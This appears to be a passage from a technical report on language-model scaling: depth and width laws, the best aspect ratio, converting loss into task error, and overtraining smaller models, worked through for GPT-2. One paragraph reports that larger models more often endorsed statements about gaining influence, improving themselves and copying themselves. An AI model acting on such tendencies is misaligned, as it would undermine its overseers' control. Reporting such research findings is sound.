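Loss falls more steeply with depth if the layers approximate a smooth process. Following a curve in ℓ straight steps causes an error of about 1/ℓ² at each step. If these errors are independent, their sum is about √ℓ times as large, or 1/ℓ^1.5, and the loss scales as the square of that sum, 1/ℓ³. If the errors all point the same way, their sum is about 1/ℓ and the loss scales as 1/ℓ².

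### Testing the accounts in toy networks

Liu and colleagues checked this arithmetic in small, controlled networks. They trained student networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate the output probabilities of a teacher network with 128 layers and random weights. All the networks had a width of 32 and no attention. The teacher's process was smooth when all its layers shared the same weights and irregular when each layer had its own random weights.

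With an irregular teacher, the students' loss fell as about 1/ℓ in every setting. With a smooth teacher, the exponent reached about 3 after full training, as the calculation predicts. When the team gave each student layer a more accurate method of following a curve, the exponent for a smooth teacher rose to about 4, short of the predicted 5. For an irregular teacher it stayed near 1, as expected if the layers are averaging estimates rather than following a curve.

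However, the exponent alone isn't enough to determine what happens in language models. When the smooth teacher put most of its probability on a few outputs, training was much slower and the students' exponent was also near 1. Next-token probabilities in language models are often this lopsided, since many next tokens are nearly certain. Liu and colleagues argue that the fitted depth term describes models after training has converged, which would rule out slow training as the explanation, but large models may not have fully converged in this respect.

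The changes from layer to layer are nearly unrelated, which is separate evidence for averaging. But students of the smooth teacher also made changes that were far from aligned, though more aligned than those made by students of the irregular teacher. Averaging is the best supported of the three accounts, but nobody has derived it from how language models are built and trained.

### Attention or the data as the source of the exponent

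In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025) offer a rival theory in which the depth exponent comes from the data. They analysed transformers that receive examples of a linear relationship in the prompt and predict the answer for a new input. To make the mathematics solvable, they used linear attention, which omits the softmax step that normally turns scores into weights concentrated on the best matches.

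Such a model can learn to perform one step of gradient descent on the prompt's examples in each layer. These steps correct errors quickly along directions in which the inputs vary a lot, and slowly along the others. With well-chosen steps, the fraction of the error left along a direction after ℓ layers is about (1 − λ)^ℓ, where λ is the inputs' variance along that direction divided by their largest variance along any direction. When λ is a half, less than 2% of the error remains after 6 layers. When λ is a hundredth, 94% remains after 6 layers and 62% after 48.

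If the strengths follow a power law, these errors add up to a loss proportional to ℓ^(−β), where β depends on the data. The best shape also depends on the data, and its depth grows as a power of width that need not be 1. When every prompt is long enough and has the same statistical structure, the model can memorise that structure, and one layer does as well as many.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*, restored the softmax step in attention. In an easy task, the model had to find the example most similar to a new input and copy its label. With linear attention, loss fell as a power of depth, with an exponent that varied with the data, as in the rival theory. A single layer of softmax attention solved the task by concentrating on the matching example.

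A harder task required the model to predict the average label of the two most similar examples. Linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers, because it can't pick out two examples and ignore the rest. With softmax attention, the loss kept falling roughly as 1/ℓ for every kind of data tested, towards a much lower floor (1.27 instead of 23.1 in one typical case). Each layer attended to the right examples with slightly different errors, and the final output averaged these errors. The error shared by all layers remained, probably because softmax can't consistently give each of the two examples a weight of one half and everything else zero.

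This shows how averaging might arise from attention, but the design makes averaging easy to obtain. In the main experiments, every layer worked from the same unchanged examples and added 1/ℓ of its result, so the model was equivalent to averaging the outputs of parallel predictors. Peng and colleagues found similar signs of 1/ℓ when they made the model more like an ordinary transformer, but they say that averaging may not be the main mechanism in language models.

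Each view may hold at a different stage of training. According to Liu and Gore, a theory based on the statistics of language predicts an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 for training data, which matches early training, but the exponent later in training is closer to 1/3. Training models of the same shapes on several very different kinds of text would test the depth exponent directly. If it changes with the text, the rival theory holds for language models as well as for its regression problems.

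### The best aspect ratio

If the inverse laws for width and depth hold, the best shape for a given N follows from a small calculation. Making a model 1% wider reduces the width term by 1%. Because N is about 12ℓm², the model must also lose 2% of its layers, which raises the depth term by 2%. At the best shape these two effects cancel, so the width term must be twice the depth term:

381/m = 2 × 2.98/ℓ

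m/ℓ = 381 ÷ (2 × 2.98) ≈ 64

A model with GPT-2's N would do best with about 31 layers and a width of about 1,990. Its loss would be only 0.013 nats lower than with GPT-2's actual 48 layers and width of 1,600, because loss changes slowly near the best shape. Liu and Gore report that the penalty stays below 5% of the reducible loss for aspect ratios of about 20 to 180. Recalculating from their coefficients gives a penalty of about 7% at both ends of that range, and 5% at aspect ratios of about 24 and 158. For a model of GPT-2's size, 7% is about 0.04 nats.

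With a fixed amount of computation, 1% more parameters means 1% fewer training tokens. At the best balance of width and depth, their combined terms in the loss fall as N^(−1/3), where N is the number of parameters. The data term falls as D^(−1/3), where D is the number of training tokens. Because the exponents are the same, loss is lowest when the data term equals the width and depth terms combined. Data then accounts for half of the reducible loss, width for a third and depth for a sixth.

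Halving only the depth of such a model doubles the depth term, which adds about 17% to the reducible loss. Halving N by reducing width and depth in proportion adds 13%, and halving it by reducing width alone adds 14%. Removing layers therefore raises the loss slightly more than the other two ways of halving a model that starts with the ideal shape. A model trained on far more text has a smaller data term, so halving its depth adds a larger share, up to a third.

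GPT-2 starts with more layers than the ideal, and the order is different. These are calculated changes with the same training text.

| Version of the largest GPT-2 | Layers × width | Width term, nats | Depth term, nats | Rise in loss, nats | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 × 1,600 | 0.238 | 0.062 | – | – |
| Half, by dropping layers | 24 × 1,600 | 0.238 | 0.124 | 0.06 | 6% |
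| Half, same proportions | 38 × 1,270 | 0.300 | 0.078 | 0.08 | 8% |
| A tenth, same proportions | 22 × 743 | 0.513 | 0.135 | 0.35 | 42% |
| 6 layers, same width | 6 × 1,600 | 0.238 | 0.497 | 0.43 | 54% |
| 6 layers, same N | 6 × 4,525 | 0.084 | 0.497 | 0.28 | 32% |

For a half-size GPT-2, removing layers raises the loss slightly less than shrinking the whole model in proportion. Keeping six layers at the original width would raise the loss by 0.43 nats, close to the 0.40 that the Kaplan formula gives for the reduction in parameters alone. The last row is the doubtful one, because OpenAI trained a model of nearly that shape.

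### The law against measured changes of shape

The gap that Kaplan and colleagues measured between their six-layer model and the 48-layer shape was at most about 0.07 nats. For those two shapes, the coefficients give

(381/4,288 + 2.98/6) − (381/1,600 + 2.98/48) = 0.586 − 0.300 ≈ 0.29 nats

The prediction is about four times the measured gap. Allowing for the six-layer model's slightly smaller N, which Kaplan and colleagues corrected for, lowers the prediction only to about 0.27.

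The law predicts some of the other pairs from the earlier comparison of shapes more accurately. All predictions below use the Chinchilla coefficients, and a negative number means the shallower model has the lower loss.

| Source | Deeper shape | Shallower shape | Predicted change, nats | Measured change, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 48 × 1,600 | 6 × 4,288 | +0.29 | up to +0.07 |
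| Wang and colleagues, Pre-LN | 32 × 896 | 16 × 1,216 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Fahim and Karim, 1B | 80 × 1,024 | 24 × 1,792 | −0.07 | −0.16 |
| Fahim and Karim, 3B | 72 × 1,792 | 40 × 2,432 | −0.02 | −0.16 |
| Fahim and Karim, 7B | 64 × 2,816 | 32 × 4,096 | 0.00 | −0.12 |

The law agrees with Wang and colleagues' tuned comparison, which is encouraging because both model shapes are close to ones in the Chinchilla data. For two of Fahim and Karim's pairs, the law predicts the direction of the difference correctly but greatly underestimates its size, which adds to the doubts about how they trained the deep models.

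The prediction for six layers may be off because most Chinchilla models have aspect ratios fairly close to 64, so a ratio of 715 is a long extrapolation. The depth coefficient may also be too high. Reducing it from 2.98 to about 1.6 would match the six-layer result, but the predicted change for Wang and colleagues' pair would then be about −0.06 nats, nearly three times the measured change. That comparison is rough, because coefficients can differ between datasets and tokenizers.

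A more likely explanation is that wider layers make better estimates. The formula gives every six-layer model the same depth term, whether its width is 500 or 5,000. But each layer of the wide six-layer model has about seven times as many parameters as a layer of the 48-layer one, so it presumably has a smaller error to average away. A term involving both width and depth would capture this. Liu and colleagues expected such terms to matter little when width and depth are both large, but this model has only six layers.

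Training could also have narrowed the measured gap. If OpenAI's settings suited shallow models better than deep ones, the 48-layer model's loss was higher than its depth allowed. Counting only the layers between the first and last leaves the six-layer model with four averaging layers, which makes the predicted gap larger and moves it further from the measured one.

The data make it hard to choose between these explanations. In the Chinchilla models, depth rises with width, roughly as m^0.67, so a fit can make up for too large a depth term with too small a width term. The 404 Farseer runs can't separate the two terms at all, because their width is always the same multiple of their depth. Liu and Gore also fitted the law to Pythia, but they had to determine three constants from six models, only one of which had fewer than 24 layers. They got a width coefficient of 539, a depth coefficient of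 7.26 and a best aspect ratio of 37 ± 7. With these values, going from 48 layers to 6 would raise the loss by 0.85 nats, about twelve times the measured gap.

The inverse-depth law is useful for changes within the usual range of shapes, such as halving GPT-2's layers. For a very wide six-layer model, OpenAI's measurement is a better guide. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for six layers at GPT-2's original width, so the estimate of about 0.4 nats there comes only from formulas. A new fit would probably be better based on McLeish and colleagues' models, which have 3 to 80 layers, than on Chinchilla or Pythia.

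### How depth should grow with model size

If the best aspect ratio is constant, width and depth grow in proportion and depth rises as N^(1/3), so a model with eight times the parameters should have twice the layers. The exponents below for real model families come from straight-line fits to their published dimensions on logarithmic axes.

| Models or study | Depth grows as |
|---|---|
| Inverse laws for width and depth | N^0.33 |
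| GPT-3, eight models | N^0.25 |
| Chinchilla models | N^0.25 |
| Pythia, eight models | N^0.31 |
| Google's PaLM, three models | N^0.31 |
| Best shapes in Sun and colleagues | N^0.46 |
| Best shapes in Fahim and Karim | N^0.15 |

Most developers have increased depth a little more slowly than would be optimal under the law, partly because of how they designed their small models. The three largest GPT-3 models all have an aspect ratio of about 128, so among these depth does grow as N^(1/3). Developers' choices are weak evidence about the best shape, because many teams copy the proportions of earlier models, and an aspect ratio twice or half the ideal raises the reducible loss by only about 3%.

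The last two rows come from searches for the best shape, and they differ from the law in opposite directions. Fahim and Karim found that the best depth grows as C^0.12 and the best width as C^0.34, where C is training computation. These imply the exponent of 0.15 in the table. The problems with training their deepest models would bias this exponent downwards.

At 50 million parameters, Sun and colleagues found the lowest loss with 40 layers, while the Chinchilla coefficients predict the lowest loss at about 10. Their models may be too small for the law, which describes large, well-trained models. Sun and colleagues also explain the effect of shape differently, suggesting that a good shape limits how much the network amplifies errors. Between 10 and 50 million parameters, the shapes with the lowest loss were also the ones whose outputs changed least when the input changed slightly, with a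 correlation of at least 0.95 at each size. The correlation disappeared in models of 1 and 1.6 million parameters.

When these exponents are extrapolated to much larger models, small differences between them produce large differences in predicted depth. A model with 3,000 trillion parameters would need about 10^33 operations to train at 20 tokens per parameter, more than three billion times GPT-3's total. Scaling up from Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, would give this model about 1,150 layers with an exponent of 0.25, about 2,000 with 0.30 and 2,800 with 1/3. Using the best aspect ratio of 64 directly would give about 3,900.

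The number of layers matters at that scale because it limits how many steps a transformer can perform in sequence before it produces a token. The inverse-depth law doesn't narrow the range of suitable depths much. A 2,000-layer model of that size would have an aspect ratio of about 177 and, under the law, a reducible loss within about 7% of the lowest possible. A developer could therefore halve the recommended depth to make the model faster, with only a small increase in loss.

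## Turning a change in loss into a change in task error

A half-size GPT-2 should have a loss about 0.08 nats higher than the original, but a developer can't tell from that figure alone how many more questions the smaller model will get wrong. The usual method is to predict the loss from the model's size and training text, then convert it into downstream error, the share of wrong answers on tasks such as question answering, using a curve fitted to models whose loss and error are both known.

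### From loss to average error

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public text collections: C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They measured each model's loss on held-out C4 text and its average error on 17 tasks. Within each training collection, the two followed a simple curve:

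Err(L) = ε − k × e^(−γL)

The constant ε is the error that a very poor model approaches, while k and γ set how far and how fast error falls as loss decreases. Since perplexity is e^L, the formula is a power law in perplexity.

The paper's 2024 preprint lists the fitted constants. For RedPajama they are ε = 0.857, k = 2.21 and γ = 0.715. A reasonable starting loss for a GPT-2-sized model is 2.80 nats, which is about what the team's loss formula gives for 1.4 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. The conversion for a half-size version then goes as follows:

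1. At 2.80 nats, e^(−0.715 × 2.80) is 0.135. Multiplying by 2.21 gives 0.298, and 0.857 − 0.298 is an error of 55.9%.
2. At 2.88 nats, the same steps give 57.5%.
3. The smaller model therefore gets about 1.7 more questions wrong in every hundred.

The table applies this to the other versions of GPT-2, using the loss estimates from earlier sections.

| Version of the largest GPT-2 | Rise in loss, nats | Average error | Rise in error, points |
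|---|---|---|---|
| Original (assumed loss of 2.80) | – | 55.9% | – |
| Half, same proportions | 0.08 | 57.5% | 1.7 |
| A tenth, same proportions | 0.35 | 62.5% | 6.6 |
| 6 layers, same width | 0.40 | 63.3% | 7.4 |
| 6 layers, same N | up to 0.07 | up to 57.3% | up to 1.5 |

The constants for C4 and RefinedWeb give 5.8 and 6.7 points for the tenth-size model, so the choice of training collection matters little here.

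The curve is steeper at low loss. An extra 0.1 nats adds 0.9 points of error to a model with a loss of 4.0, 2.1 points at 2.8 and 3.6 points at 2.0. But halving a strong model adds fewer nats than halving a weak one. The corrected formula predicts that halving a 70-billion-parameter model like Chinchilla would add 0.022 nats, which would raise its error by about 0.8 points. This is an extrapolation, because the model is ten times the size of the largest one Gadre and colleagues trained.

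To test the method, the team fitted both steps to small models and predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that took 20 times as much computation to train. For RedPajama, the prediction was off by 0.05% of the true error. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, it was off by 3.6%, or roughly 2 points, which is as much as halving GPT-2's size would add to the error. The predicted difference between two sizes should be somewhat more accurate than either prediction alone, because a fit that is too high for one model is probably too high for one of similar size.

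The second step also needs larger models than the first. Gadre and colleagues used about 100 hours of processor time to train the models for the loss formula and about 1,000 to train those for the error curve. When they left the largest of these, with 1.4 billion parameters, out of the RedPajama error fit, their prediction for the 6.9-billion-parameter model was off by 10.6% instead of 0.05%.

### Averages and single tasks

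The same method did much worse on individual tasks. These are the relative errors of its predictions for the 6.9-billion-parameter models:

| Training text | ARC-Easy (science questions) | LAMBADA | OpenBook QA | HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

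This is partly because some tests are small. COPA, a test of cause and effect, has 100 questions, so a model that would get 70% right in the long run can easily score 65% or 75%. If 17 tasks have independent errors of similar size, averaging them divides the random error by about four.

Sampling error doesn't explain the miss on HellaSwag, which has over 10,000 questions and a sampling error of only about half a point. The fitted curve had the wrong shape for that task. Tasks start to improve at different losses, and some improve abruptly, so a curve fitted to small models can overshoot on one task and undershoot on another. These misses largely cancel in the average. Predictions for single tasks are much less stable. Adding the 1.4-billion-parameter model to the RefinedWeb fit cut the miss on the average from 16% to 3% but raised the miss on HellaSwag from 7% to 82%.

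A developer can therefore use the average to choose between model sizes, but a product usually depends on a few tasks, which need their own tests.

### Irregular trends

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined the 46 tasks from which Gadre and colleagues had chosen their 17. Performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to classify.

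The 39% is partly due to the models' small size. Gadre and colleagues picked their 17 tasks because at least one 154-million-parameter model beat guessing by 10 points on each, and many of the remaining tasks were too hard. On MathQA, for example, all the models stayed close to chance. Larger models might show a regular trend there, but someone shrinking GPT-2 is working with models of this size, so the warning applies.

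A trend can also depend on the experiment. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that a second research group had also tested on its own models. Scores on CommonsenseQA improved steadily in one group's results and went up and down in the other's, possibly because the groups offered different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend only in the first group's results, because the second group's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

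The choice of text for measuring loss caused a more serious problem. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4 text, models trained on RedPajama seemed better at CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, than models trained on C4 with the same loss. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the order reversed.

This last problem arises when the models have different training data, so a smaller GPT-2 trained on the original's text would avoid it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes an encouraging 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. With the training data held fixed, loss corresponded to capability across changes in model size, training settings, design and even tokenizer. The claim about tokenizers is hard to reconcile with Schaeffer and Koyejo's finding that bits per byte was nearly useless for predicting benchmark scores across 85 models.

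Models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer can also have nearly the same loss but different task accuracy. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) trained two such models, each with 24 layers and a billion parameters. For one, they added a term to the training objective that pushed each block of four layers to resemble the next. The perplexities were almost identical, at 7.40 and 7.38, but accuracy on mathematics word problems was 29.3% for the ordinary model and 36.4% for the other. On a set of simple reasoning tasks, it was 47.5% and 57.2%. Some of this could be chance, since a weaker version of the same term lowered the reasoning score to 42.5%. Still, several other versions improved accuracy on both kinds of task without improving perplexity, so loss doesn't fully determine what a model can do.

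### How an all-or-nothing score creates a jump

Some sudden jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a task requires an answer of n tokens and gives credit only if every token is right. A model that assigns each correct token a probability p, and samples its answer token by token, succeeds with probability p^n. In terms of the loss L on the answer,

accuracy = e^(−nL)

Gadre and colleagues credit this calculation to a 2023 paper by Schaeffer and others, and point out that it is a special case of their own curve, with ε and k equal to 1 and γ equal to the length of the answer. Calculated values for short and long answers look very different:

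| Probability of each correct token | Loss on the answer, nats per token | Accuracy, 1 token | Accuracy, 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 70% | 3% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 80% | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99% | 90% |

Read from top to bottom, the last column shows a growing model that appears to have no ability and then acquires it quickly, although the probability of each token rises steadily. Read from bottom to top, it shows a shrinking model losing that ability sharply. When the probability of each token drops from 0.95 to 0.90, the loss on the answer rises by only 0.05 nats per token, but accuracy falls from 60% to 35%.

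Multiple-choice scores have a similar threshold, because a model gets full credit for a question if the right option is the most probable, even by a small margin, and no credit otherwise. A model can lose a lot of confidence in the right answers before its score changes, and then the score changes quickly.

How a task is scored doesn't explain every jump in performance. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which some jumps remained under other measures, and a 2024 study by Du and colleagues linked certain abilities to a threshold in the loss.

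### Smoother measures and direct fits

One remedy is to track the probability of the correct answer instead of the share of right answers. Meta did this for Llama 3 by first predicting the loss on a benchmark's correct answers from training computation, then using an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into accuracy. A task-specific loss should track performance on the task more closely than the loss on general web text does.

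The format of the questions matters too. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested the MMLU exam questions in three formats in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*.

| What the model has to predict | Variation in loss that scale explains | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The letter of the answer | 28% | 82.0% |
| The text of the answer, with no options shown | 68% | 57.7% |
| The letter and text together, with options shown | 61% | 81.3% |

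The usual letter format produced good scores but an erratic trend, and a format combining letter and text kept most of the advantages of each. With the combined format, an S-shaped curve fitted to the team's own models also predicted the accuracy of OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models from their loss. Better formats would probably remove some of the irregularity that Lourie and colleagues found.

Even so, a developer may need more than one loss. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), a paper on choosing training text, predicted benchmark accuracy well from losses on over 200 validation sets. Such data are easy to collect because every saved checkpoint of a training run provides another pair of loss and accuracy. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also looks for better predictors than the ordinary loss, and extrapolates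 them from early checkpoints to about 18 times as much training.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, dropped the loss altogether. Working at Apple, they ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the rescaled accuracy Q followed

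−ln Q = A / C^α

where C is training computation, and A and α differ for each benchmark. On models larger than those in the fit, this formula missed by 1.5 percentage points on average, while two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. The link between loss and accuracy was strong in their data. They think the two-step method did worse because errors in the predicted loss grew when the second step converted them to accuracy. If so, someone who has already trained the smaller model and measured its loss avoids much of the problem.

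For a cut in parameters with the same training text, the useful version is

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

which has the form of the Chinchilla formula without the floor. Its average error on held-out models was 1.8 points.

These formulas also indicate which tasks lose the most accuracy after a cut. If a cut raises −ln Q by 20%, a rescaled accuracy of 90% falls to 88%, 37% falls to 30%, and 5% falls to 3%. The drop in points is largest at about 37%, on tasks the model has partly learned. A benchmark on which the original model does very well or very badly will make the smaller model look better than it is.

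Krajewski and colleagues' results conflict with Lourie and colleagues' less than they seem to, because Krajewski's team fitted only runs that beat guessing by at least 5 points, on popular benchmarks, with one mixture of training text. Even then, their prediction for a set of school mathematics problems was off by 5.6 points. When they trained on C4 alone, which contains little code or mathematics, the models scored close to chance on both. Task accuracy seems to be predictable when a model can already do the task to some extent and the training text and test format stay the same.

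### Facts go before reading

A single error rate hides large differences between abilities. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) compared a model's ability to recall facts from training with its ability to use information in the prompt. They removed a growing share of the weights from OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters, without retraining. The table shows the share of weights they could remove before accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value (from 60% to below 57%, for example).

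| Task | Where the answer is | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, question only | Memory | 30% |
| WebQuestions, question only | Memory | 40% |
| TriviaQA with a supporting passage | Prompt or memory | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions with a supporting passage | Prompt or memory | 60% |
| Questions with a passage that contradicts the known fact | Prompt | 70% |
| Learning a simple classification rule from examples | Prompt | 60% |

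The fifth row is the best evidence that the two abilities are separate. The passage gives a made-up answer, so a model that relied on memory would get the question wrong.

Jin and colleagues found the same order in smaller models trained from scratch. Cutting the size by more than 30% clearly reduced factual recall, while models that were 60% to 70% smaller kept most of their ability to work with the prompt. The difference is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of pruning. A plausible explanation is that each fact takes up some storage, while a procedure for finding an answer in a passage takes up the same amount regardless of how many passages it is used on.

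A developer who halves a large model could therefore recover much of the lost accuracy by putting relevant documents in the prompt. It is less clear that this works for GPT-2. Jin and colleagues' models were at least eight times larger, and the GPT-3 model with 125 million parameters did worse on LAMBADA when the prompt contained solved examples. A model that has barely learned to use examples is unlikely to keep that ability after losing 60% of its parameters.

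### Gaps between subjects and dialects

Held and colleagues asked whether different kinds of text improve at the same rate. They trained 255 models on three text collections, using 10^18 to 10^20 operations each, and fitted a power law to the ratio of two losses:

loss on one kind of text ÷ loss on another = G × C^d

If d is negative, the first kind is catching up as computation grows. If it is positive, the gap is widening.

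On MMLU, the gap between subjects was smaller in larger models. Among models trained on openly licensed text, the smallest did 29% worse on the humanities than on science and technology, and the largest scored within 5% on the two. With filtered web text, the gap narrowed only from 21% to 12%. Making a model smaller should therefore hurt its humanities score more than its science and technology score, at least for models this small.

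Models improved on every English dialect tested as they were scaled up, but at different rates. Each tenfold increase in computation narrowed the gap between Canadian and American English by 0.3% to 0.5% and widened the gaps for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English by 0.3% to 0.9%. The gap for Singaporean English stayed about the same. How quickly a dialect caught up was strongly correlated with the number of English speakers online in its country when researchers collected the texts, which suggests that the differences come from the amount of training text in each dialect.

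Held and colleagues then varied model size and training text separately. Changing the size shifted the gaps between dialects, while adding text to a model of fixed size improved every dialect about equally. So training a small model for longer may restore its average loss without restoring the larger model's balance between dialects. But the shifts are under 1% for a tenfold change in size, so they would be hard to detect in a model cut in half.

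They also tested models on questions that Anthropic had written to measure risky behaviour. With more computation, models became more likely to endorse statements about improving themselves, gaining influence and copying themselves, but not statements about scheming or resisting correction. Smaller models seem to lose some unwanted tendencies along with their abilities, though the models tested were trained only to predict text.

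### Layers applied and parameters stored

Removing layers reduces both parameters and sequential steps. Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, separate the two by passing each token's vector through the same few layers several times. A six-layer model looped four times applies 24 layers but stores the parameters of only six.

Saunshi and colleagues trained looped and ordinary models on 250 billion tokens, all with the same width as their 24-layer, billion-parameter model. The last four columns give accuracy in percent. The "reasoning" column covers artificial tasks that require no world knowledge.

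| Model | Perplexity | Facts from memory | Questions on a passage | Maths word problems | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, looped twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 8 layers | 8.75 | 6.3 | 22.7 | 17.1 | 33.0 |
| 6 layers | 9.25 | 4.0 | 19.3 | 17.7 | 24.1 |
| 6 layers, looped four times | 8.42 | 8.2 | 28.7 | 29.8 | 56.1 |
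| 4 layers, looped six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

The ordinary models are the closest published match to a six-layer GPT-2 with its original width. Going from 24 layers to 6 raised their loss by 0.22 nats. The Kaplan formula predicts 0.22 for a fourfold cut in parameters, while the inverse-depth law with its Chinchilla coefficients predicts 0.37. This supports using the Kaplan figure of about 0.40 nats for GPT-2's drop from 48 layers to 6.

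Task accuracy fell more than the 25% rise in perplexity suggests. The six-layer model lost 64% of the original's accuracy on recalling facts from memory, 43% on questions about a passage, 40% on word problems and 49% on reasoning. Across 15 tasks (all but the artificial ones), average accuracy fell by 11.4 points. Gadre and colleagues' RedPajama curve would predict a drop of about 8 points for the same rise in loss, although the tests and the text are different.

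Looping the six layers four times, which adds no parameters, recovered 58% of the lost accuracy on facts and all of it on word problems. On the artificial reasoning tasks, the looped model beat the 24-layer one. Recalling facts seems to depend mostly on the number of stored parameters, while these forms of reasoning seem to depend mostly on the number of layers applied.

Models with nearly the same loss can still differ in task error. The eight-layer model has a perplexity of 8.75, and the four-layer model looped six times has a perplexity of 8.79. They recall facts about equally well, but the looped model scores 7.7 points higher on word problems and 23.9 points higher on reasoning.

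Saunshi and colleagues trained small models to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers without writing intermediate steps. On sums of 32 numbers, a one-layer model got none right, a model that looped a single layer 12 times got 99.6% right, and an ordinary 12-layer model got 100%.

A model needs enough layers to carry out a long calculation, but ordinary training on text may not teach it to use them well. The 24-layer model did worse on reasoning than a looped six-layer model, which fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that later layers contribute no more to harder questions than to easier ones.

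### When perplexity understates the harm

Few tokens in ordinary text require a long calculation, so the loss on those tokens barely affects the average. Suppose that one token in a hundred requires one, and that a shallow model's loss is 2 nats higher than a deeper model's on those tokens and the same on the rest. The shallow model's average loss is then only 0.02 nats higher, which is easy to overlook, but it may fail most problems that depend on such tokens.

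This matters most for the wide six-layer GPT-2, for which the error curve predicts a rise in task error of at most 1.5 points. That estimate is reasonable for factual recall. It could be far too low for arithmetic or questions that require following a chain of references, especially if the model has to answer immediately. Nobody has published task scores for this shape, so a developer would have to test it on problems that need more and more steps and see when its accuracy falls behind the 48-layer model's.

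Written reasoning makes up for part of the missing depth. A model that generates intermediate steps processes each new token before producing the next, so every token adds another pass through all the layers. A six-layer model that generates 20 tokens before its answer can apply 126 layers in sequence, compared with 48 for the full GPT-2 answering immediately. Saunshi and colleagues describe this as a kind of looping, and prove that a looped model can in principle reproduce any fixed number of reasoning steps generated by a model of similar size.

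Writing out steps passes on less information than looping, though. Each written token is one choice from a vocabulary of about 50,000, or at most 16 bits, while a loop passes on the whole vector. Mistakes also accumulate. If each of 20 steps is right 98% of the time and the model never corrects itself, the final answer is right 67% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 36%. A smaller model that makes slightly more mistakes per step can therefore do much worse on long problems. Each extra token also takes time and computation, and written steps can't supply a fact that the smaller model never stored.

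## Training a smaller model to the same loss

Most of the estimates so far kept the training text fixed and let the loss rise. A developer can instead keep the loss the same by training the smaller model on more text. This requires a longer training run but no access to the larger model. Researchers use the term overtraining for training a model on more text than would give the lowest loss for the computation used.

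### How much more computation it takes

A compute-optimal model has N parameters and is trained on D tokens, chosen to give the lowest loss for the computation used. A smaller model with kN parameters needs dD tokens to reach the same loss. If k is known, d can be derived from the Chinchilla formula in a few steps.

1. At the optimum, moving a little computation from text to parameters leaves the loss unchanged. Having 1% more parameters lowers the parameter term by α%, and having 1% fewer tokens raises the data term by β%. These cancel only if α times the parameter term equals β times the data term. With the corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, the data term is 0.95 times the parameter term.
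2. Cutting the parameters to a fraction k multiplies the parameter term by k^(−α). For a half-size model, that is 1.27.
3. To keep the loss the same, the data term has to fall by as much as the parameter term rose, so d^(−β) = 1 − (β/α) × (k^(−α) − 1).
4. For a half-size model, the right-hand side is 1 − 1.052 × 0.273, or 0.713. That gives d = 0.713^(−1/0.366), or 2.52 times the text.
5. Computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it changes by a factor of 0.5 × 2.52, or 1.26.

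N and D cancel out, so the result is the same for small and large models. De Vries's *Go smol or go home* (2023) used DeepMind's original constants for this analysis and found that a half-size model needs 20% more computation and a quarter-size model 188% more. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected a year later, those figures rise to 26% and about 350%.

Kaplan and colleagues had derived a similar expression in 2020 from their own fit of loss against model size and training steps:

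extra computation = k × [1 + (0.76/0.077) × (1 − k^(−0.077))]^(−1/0.76)

Here 0.077 is the exponent for parameters and 0.76 the exponent for training steps. The table shows values calculated from both formulas.

| Size, as a share of the optimum | Text needed, Chinchilla | Computation, Chinchilla | Computation, Kaplan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.4× | 1.03× | 1.04× |
| 50% | 2.5× | 1.26× | 1.39× |
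| 40% | 3.9× | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| 33% | 6.3× | 2.1× | 4.9× |
| 25% | 17.9× | 4.5× | cannot reach the loss |
| 20% | 70× | 14× | cannot reach the loss |

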